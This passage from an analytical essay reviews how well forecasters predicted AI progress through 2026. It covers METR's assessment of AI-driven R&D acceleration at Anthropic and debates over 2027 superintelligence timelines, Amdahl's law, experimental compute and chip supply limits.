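Panels of forecasters give a broader test, because they all answer the same questions and their forecasts can be checked without interpreting a story. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

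| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four happened. If we treat them as yes-or-no questions, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

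Both groups were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to take 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. These are only two examples, but both involve building industrial equipment.

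Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which made some of them easy to predict with this rule.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results much more accurately in a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents joined mainly through a newsletter and social media, so they are not typical of AI researchers.

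| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

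Respondents were very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, which is roughly the pattern expected from unbiased forecasts. Their large errors were on questions other than benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many assumed would have given at most $19 billion, which was still too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's biological and chemical weapons risk from medium to high, which it did.

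Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate in their short-term forecasts than those who expected it later. They predicted higher scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

### The expert panel and Todd's scores

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has made many forecasts about 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has scored some of them along with his own.

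On FrontierMath, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. The size of the miss is uncertain because the benchmark changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the 94% almost certainly comes from the revised version. If every faulty problem had also had a wrong official answer, even a perfect AI would have scored below 60% on the old version. But the 40% score came before the revision and passed Todd's figure a year early, so his forecast was too slow on either version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest problems, which are in a separate set.

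The error on programming contests was similar. Todd predicted that the best AI would score 23% on the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but the best AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

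The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are the most revealing because we can calculate the growth rate they imply. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

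Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months left in the year takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is close to METR's trend since 2019 and much slower than its trend since 2023. METR's November result suggests around 10 hours, though on a new set of tasks. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, was closer to that than 3.4 was.

Todd gives two reasons for such errors, and both fit these numbers. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. Suppose an AI's score rises from 2% to 4% in half a year. A forecaster who adds two points every six months expects 10% after another year and a half, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32%. The doubling has to stop as the score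 approaches 100%, but the forecast will be badly wrong long before then.

Revenue also grew faster than the panel expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies may prove too high, which would make it his only scored forecast that was too optimistic.

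### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics, where AI solved a famous open problem nearly 30 years before the surveyed researchers' median date of about 2054. People who followed AI closely didn't expect this either. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he assumed that problems that need a new idea were much harder for AI than hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few correct forecasts, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

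Working mathematicians were also surprised. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that in March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, set out to challenge predictions he considered overblown. The discussion led him to bet that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and by August 2026 he had conceded.

These misses are strong evidence that the dates experts predict for a specific ability can be decades too late, but weaker evidence about abilities that are harder to score, and so harder to train, such as managing a project or choosing what to research.

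### Company leaders

Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, and offers the rule of thumb that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse impression of forecasters' accuracy. By September 2026, this small independent project had settled five prominent forecasts and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. The fourth came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. The only hit was a forecast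 about AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The ledger's editors look for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than average. They mark each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts as a miss, just like one that is off by 30 years. Todd considers the size of the error, which is more useful for planning. Under his rule, leaders' dates are too early but still informative.

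Vague claims also get different grades from different people. Altman wrote only that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025, without defining what joining the workforce meant. The ledger lists this as a miss. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a very similar claim in AI 2027, that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees", as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Both grades are defensible, so neither is much evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

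### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and a race between the United States and China. Several people have since graded its predictions.

A scorecard posted at the two-year mark covers eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It lists three as on track: AI models would outpace college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, and investment would accelerate towards trillion-dollar sums. Investment has exceeded his projection. The scorecard marks as wrong the prediction that freely available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead, because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind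 the best proprietary ones. The other four, including AGI by 2027 and a government-run AGI project by 2027 or 2028, were still undecided.

Some readers disputed the grade on the one prediction marked a clear failure, since the best models are still proprietary. The grader chose a broader reading of the prediction because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI companies' secrets depends on it. That choice seems right, though the disagreement shows how much a scorecard of eight items depends on interpretation.

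An earlier scorecard, from March 2026, listed revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure in March was about $60 billion. The forecast came true almost on time if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic counts, but it had not come true by September if a single company has to earn that much. Claude did most of the analysis for the March scorecard and much of the research and drafting for the later one, so both are more useful as lists of evidence than as independent verdicts.

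The essay has so far received good grades for its forecasts of inputs, such as computing power and investment, and mixed grades for its forecasts of politics and competition. Its main claim is still untested because its "by 2027" deadline is more than a year away.

### Jobs, growth and public attention

Cautious forecasters did well on slower-moving outcomes. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. He himself wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

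Public attention grew more slowly than forecasters expected. In the 2025 survey, some respondents thought that more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, citing job losses and fears about safety. The true figure was below 1%.

Use of AI at work grew a little faster than expected. Most of the panel predicted that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. An increase of that size can easily fail to show up in national productivity figures.

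These results are less impressive than they look, because almost nobody with a published model had predicted mass unemployment by 2026. A forecaster who says that little will change in the next 18 months will usually be right about the economy, whether AGI is two years away or forty. The results are still evidence against the assumption that a jump in benchmark scores will quickly produce a similar jump in output. The main exception among economic outcomes is revenue, which grew faster than even people with short timelines expected, although $100 billion a year is still very small compared with the world economy.

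### What the record can support

Recent errors in forecasting AI capabilities and revenue have mostly been underestimates. The 2022 tournament, the expert panel and the survey of researchers all erred in this direction, and only company leaders and the most aggressive scenarios clearly expected progress too early. The recent trend is probably a better starting point for forecasting next year's test scores than an assumed slowdown.

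These errors don't show that forecasts of AGI are also too late, partly because the questions are closely related. Todd attributes many of his errors to doubt about whether the faster trend would continue. FrontierMath scores, programming contest results and time horizons all improve when companies train better models, and revenue tends to follow. A forecaster who underestimates the models can therefore get ten questions wrong for the same reason.

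How much these surprises should change someone's estimate depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone gives very short timelines a 20% probability, and thinks a surprise like the recent ones is twice as likely if timelines are very short than if they aren't. One surprise would raise that probability to 33%, and ten independent surprises would raise it to more than 99%. If the ten are really one surprise measured ten times, the probability should still be about 33%. The evidence is probably worth more than one surprise, since the 2022 tournament covered an earlier period and also found forecasts that were too low, but it is worth far fewer than ten.

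Todd's review also covers only 18 months, during which companies were rapidly expanding a new kind of training. Forecasters who assumed that trends would slow were wrong in those months, but they might have been right in others. Neither the 2025 survey nor the 2023 review of the researchers' 2016 forecasts found a general tendency to underestimate benchmark results.

Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to larger questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because only one thinks the benchmarks measure the important abilities. Lifland, for instance, had a median AGI forecast of about 2031 when Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, was arguing that AGI was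 several decades away. Higher benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement unless the two first agree on what the scores mean.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that a long-running panel, which asks the same experts repeatedly, could show which of them respond best to new evidence, rather than just which ones happened to start with an early date. Separating skill from luck will take several more years of answers.

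The events that matter most for a 2027 timeline also have no precedent, so forecasts of such events have no track record. A reviewer of AI 2027 argued at Second Thoughts that people who expect an explosive acceleration and people who expect a more complicated path make similar predictions for the period before AI is very capable. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear earlier but will need careful interpretation. The next questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

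## Does faster AI research justify forecasts for 2027?

The shortest current forecasts assume that AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI, and that it will soon speed it up much more. For a long time, outsiders had little evidence of this beyond employees' impressions and the companies' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, provided better evidence. The AI Futures Project calls the assessment the largest single reason for moving its forecasts to 2027.

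### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown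 calls*. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

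That confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the benchmarks. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the pooled figure is a poor guide to Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain.

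METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One candidate is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of four capability measures had accelerated by April and attributes the acceleration to these models. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

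Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and to avoid helping other developers, it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for the 80%. Readers therefore have to take the 80% on trust, although the 1.9 has published support. METR writes that even with full access, it found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence.

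Anthropic's estimates were similar. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than 2x. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. All these speed-up estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

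### How 1.9x became 1.7x

An acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace adds 0.9 to it. If AI supplied 80% of that addition, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

This matches the 1.7x that the AI Futures Project used. With METR's rounder figure of 2x, the answer would be 1.8x. With the pooled figure of 1.4, it would be only 1.32x, barely above Greenblatt's forecast for this year, which Mowshowitz reports was a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x. So METR's finding could be very surprising or hardly surprising, depending on which reasonable analysis of the benchmarks we use.

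### The forecast of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's assessment. They calculated that a 1.7x speed-up from AI put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although events had lagged behind it on most earlier measures. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the team's forecasters thought a SAR likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%.

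They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
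| Use a simple model of self-improvement by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further. It still gives 2027 because that rate is well above the old one. The automation method uses a graph that Anthropic had shared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains the purpose of such figures and proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. The uplift-per-point method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI made no meaningful contribution until the past year. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

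The last method starts with the full AI Futures Model and discards every simulation in which AI's contribution doesn't match METR's estimate for November. The remaining simulations have a median of February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line forecast because AI keeps speeding up the research and most of these simulations start with AI whose research taste is already higher, about that of a median human researcher. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moves the median later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in most runs that match only the November figure.

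The agreement among six methods that mostly point to 2027 is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all of them depend on one year at Anthropic, through METR's estimate, the company's benchmark scores or reports from its staff. If that year was unusual, most of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

Filtering the simulations also treats 1.7x as the true value. A speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in the model, and when a rough measurement differs greatly from a forecast, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true speed-up is either 1.7x, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2x, with a prior probability of 96%. Suppose also that a study like METR's has a 60% chance of producing an estimate of about 1.7x if that is the true value, and a 5% chance if the true value is 1.2x. After such an estimate, the probability that 1.7x is correct is 0.024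 / (0.024 + 0.048), or 33%. With a prior of 15% instead of 4%, it would be 68%.

The AI Futures Project's old model was probably overconfident, so the higher starting point may be fairer. But the team could not reach strong conclusions about why its model had failed to predict the speed-up, so it is hard to know how far to trust the same model's dates for what comes next.

### Cotra's extrapolation

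Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the finding is more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress.

Capabilities improve through more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the overall rate of improvement requires software to improve three times as fast, because its contribution must rise from one half to three halves of the old total. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

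Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them equal weight:

software progress = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so the boost to labour has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, each researcher would have to be working about 10 times as fast. Hiring 10 times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

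If AI keeps improving, the researchers should speed up further, and they will then improve AI even faster. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds like this, but she calls the extrapolation "naive". She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

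Cotra's 10x is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but the two figures lend each other little support because the 12x comes from informal polls in which staff clicked emoji on Slack. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Output figures are also weak evidence of faster work. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

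### Amdahl's law

A large speed-up in part of a job can have a surprisingly small effect on the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work 10 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, an overall speed-up of about 3.6x. Even if AI did the 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5x.

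| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 17x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Steve Newman, who reviewed AI 2027 on the blog Second Thoughts, described the scenario as a bet against this law. In its takeoff forecast, a SAR makes AI research progress 25 times as fast, and more advanced AIs make it 250 times as fast or more. A 250-fold speedup is possible only if the work AI can't accelerate made up less than 0.4% of the original total. Newman objected that research involves many different activities, and that a single slow one is enough to hold up the rest.

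Amdahl's law is compatible with METR's finding, because making about 56% of the work ten times faster is enough to double the overall speed. The law is a much better argument against the later claim that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would lead to superintelligence within months.

It also assumes that people keep doing the work in the same proportions. If thinking becomes much faster and experiments remain slow, a sensible team will choose its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. The 20 slow days might then become 10. How far this can go depends on whether planning can replace experiments, which is the main issue in the debate about computing power.

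### Experimental compute

Ege Erdil argues for longer timelines partly because extra researchers may not make up for a shortage of computing power. AI companies have expanded their research staff and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the history of AI progress which mattered more. If the two are poor substitutes, a company that gained a million automated researchers but no more chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Erdil also argues that many abilities depend on data and feedback from the real world, which AIs can't produce by reasoning alone.

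Karthik Tadepalli applied a similar argument to METR's figures, which he had largely endorsed in an earlier explainer before changing his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (22 November 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x even if AI gave researchers no extra help.

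Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them. Anthropic's staff seem to agree. One told METR that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another that ideas and computing power were the only remaining bottlenecks. Greenblatt's model gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra's does:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

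If compute stays on trend, researchers must work about 7.4 times as fast to triple software progress. If experimental compute also triples, they need to work only 3 times as fast.

In a follow-up six days later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how much of the credit should move from AI to compute. If a company increases experimental compute in proportion to its researchers' speed, he attributes 55% of their joint effect to labour and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained. He concedes that this assumes a constant price for extra compute. If each doubling made extra compute much more expensive, Anthropic would have bought less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra compute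 rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

The choice of share matters about as much as the choice of benchmark analysis:

| Growth in scores, compared with before | Pace with AI's help alone, if AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.32x | 1.18x |
| 1.5x (low end of METR's interval) | 1.40x | 1.22x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 1.40x |
| 2.8x (high end of METR's interval) | 2.44x | 1.79x |

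Tadepalli's estimate is an inference about what Anthropic ought to have done. METR saw internal data on computing power that outsiders haven't seen, and may have allowed for some of this already. In a sense, AI also deserves credit for the extra experiments if its help was the reason for running them.

The source of the speed-up matters a good deal for forecasting, though. Once a better AI researcher exists, copies of it cost little to make, but chips for experiments must be bought or diverted from training or serving customers. A company that devotes a fifth of its chips to experiments can double that share only twice. After that, it has little left to reallocate, so experimental compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply. If reallocation caused much of last year's acceleration, extending the trend through 2027 will probably give dates that are too early.

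METR reported no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next 12 months, which is evidence against an immediate stall. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, and Tadepalli takes the conclusion to mean only that Anthropic can afford to keep buying compute.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Tadepalli's other main objection is that the necessary uplift is implausible. The relevant measure is what Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains that 4x means AI is as useful to the company as if its technical staff worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs were providing that much acceleration.

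Tadepalli earlier calculated that a 7x acceleration could explain an overall speed-up of about 1.6x from AI. He now notes that, if 7x were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models. The 98% figure assumes that people working in parallel are much less useful than one person working faster. If doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people, a 7x acceleration is worth as much as having 49 times as many, so the company could do without 48 out of every 49 researchers.

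OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind in the survey that implied a speed-up of at least 1.67x if output is proportional to headcount. By the rule above, a team with 1.67 times as many people works only about 1.3 times as fast. The median respondent would alternatively have given up 30% of the team's computing power to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which also implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of that size produces an overall acceleration of only 1.10x to 1.12x.

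Both numbers deserve some suspicion. People may exaggerate when asked for a multiple, and Tadepalli doubts that anyone who reported 12x would have called themselves 1,100% more productive. The survey may understate the speed-up, because it used GPT-5.2, already a capable model from late 2025, as the point of comparison. The numbers also come from different companies, the survey's from OpenAI and METR's from Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true overall effect to be somewhat above 1.12x. Asking Anthropic's researchers the question OpenAI's were asked would help show whether the speed-up is closer to 1.3x or 7x.

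Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's return to the group of leading AI companies with its newest Gemini models. If AI's help with research were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence, since outsiders can't compare the companies' internal models, and he admits that a gap between them probably remains. Still, DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

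### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns to higher benchmark scores and the exponentially growing resources that companies already need just to maintain the current pace.

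If each unit of AI progress leads to another 0.2 units by improving AI's ability to do research, that 0.2 leads to 0.04 more, then 0.008, and so on. The total is 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 units, so AI's help increases progress by 25% and the effect then dies away. For progress to continue by itself, each unit would have to produce at least one more, which is five times as much as in this example.

By the same formula, a lasting 1.7x speed-up from AI would need a loop strength of about 0.4, which is at least twice what Naam's estimate implies but less than half of what an explosion requires. The formula assumes that the loop's strength is constant, but people who expect an explosion think it will rise as AI takes over more of the research. If METR's result holds up, it suggests that Naam underestimated the loop, but it does not show that he was wrong about the explosion. Naam wrote before METR's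 assessment and relied heavily on data from OpenAI. He also acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI, as other forecasters had.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates the loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, but the size of the increase depends on how much experimental compute limits research. More research effort then produces more capable AI.

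Davidson thinks the evidence is strongest for the link from capability to labour. AI's contribution to research labour seems to have grown a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress, much less than he would have thought such growth required. This conclusion depends on the estimates of labour uplift that Tadepalli disputes. If the real acceleration was closer to 1.3x than 7x, the link is much weaker than Davidson now believes.

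The evidence only weakly supports the link from labour to total effort. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. But this is consistent with the more moderate view, which Davidson finds plausible, that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only at larger training scales, and no number of automated researchers could find those on today's chips. On Tadepalli's account, the support for the link is weaker still, because Anthropic may have expanded its experimental compute along with its labour.

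Davidson also slightly raised his estimate of the last link, from research effort to capability. If AI helped less than METR thinks and progress still doubled, each unit of research effort must have produced more than expected. Someone who doubts AI's contribution should therefore put more weight on this link, unless hiring or experimental compute had also sped up. Tadepalli's explanation relies on that exception.

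Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project. That seems right. The evidence for faster research makes a SAR in 2027 a much more serious possibility than it looked in August. But calling it probable requires accepting METR's 80% without seeing the reasons for it, and assuming that experimental compute won't become the limiting factor within a year.

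### From AI research to everything else

Reaching TED-AI takes one more step, which none of Davidson's stages covers. An AI could be better than any human at AI research and still lack the judgement of a top lawyer, salesperson or hospital manager. The AI Futures Model treats the move from SAR to TED-AI as further progress along the same path. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines dispute this assumption. They expect progress to slow at this point because other kinds of work have much less data and success in them is harder to score. Erdil's argument about real-world data also applies to this step. The objection would be weaker if a SAR could learn from far fewer examples than today's AIs do. It might, but METR studied only AI research and has no evidence on whether it would.

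The forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on a quick step from SAR to TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues say only that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. If "probably" means 70%, a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires a 50% chance that it follows a SAR by the end of 2027. The top of their range, 65%, requires a 93% chance. Three of their six methods put the SAR in the second half of 2027, which would leave at most six months for AI to go from being the best AI researcher to being the best at almost everything.

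## Will chips, electricity and construction slow AI progress?

Forecasts of advanced AI in 2027 or 2028 assume that the leading companies will keep getting much more computing power every year. Many people doubt this, usually for reasons like these:

1. AI becomes more capable largely because companies use more computing power each year.
2. Computing power can keep growing this fast only if supplies of chips, memory, electricity and buildings keep up.
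3. Those supplies take years to expand, and several are already short.
4. Computing power will therefore grow more slowly, and dates that extend the recent trend are too early.

If the premises are true, the forecast dates are too early, but the delay could be two months or ten years. To correct the dates, a forecaster has to estimate how large the slowdown will be and when it will start.

### What a working data centre needs

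Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that TSMC relies on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of a finished chip. TSMC also relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for advanced chips, which use extreme ultraviolet light to etch features smaller than a virus.

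Chip production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest limit, and a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. New chip and memory factories generally take several years to build and equip, so a decision to expand now will add little to supply in 2027.

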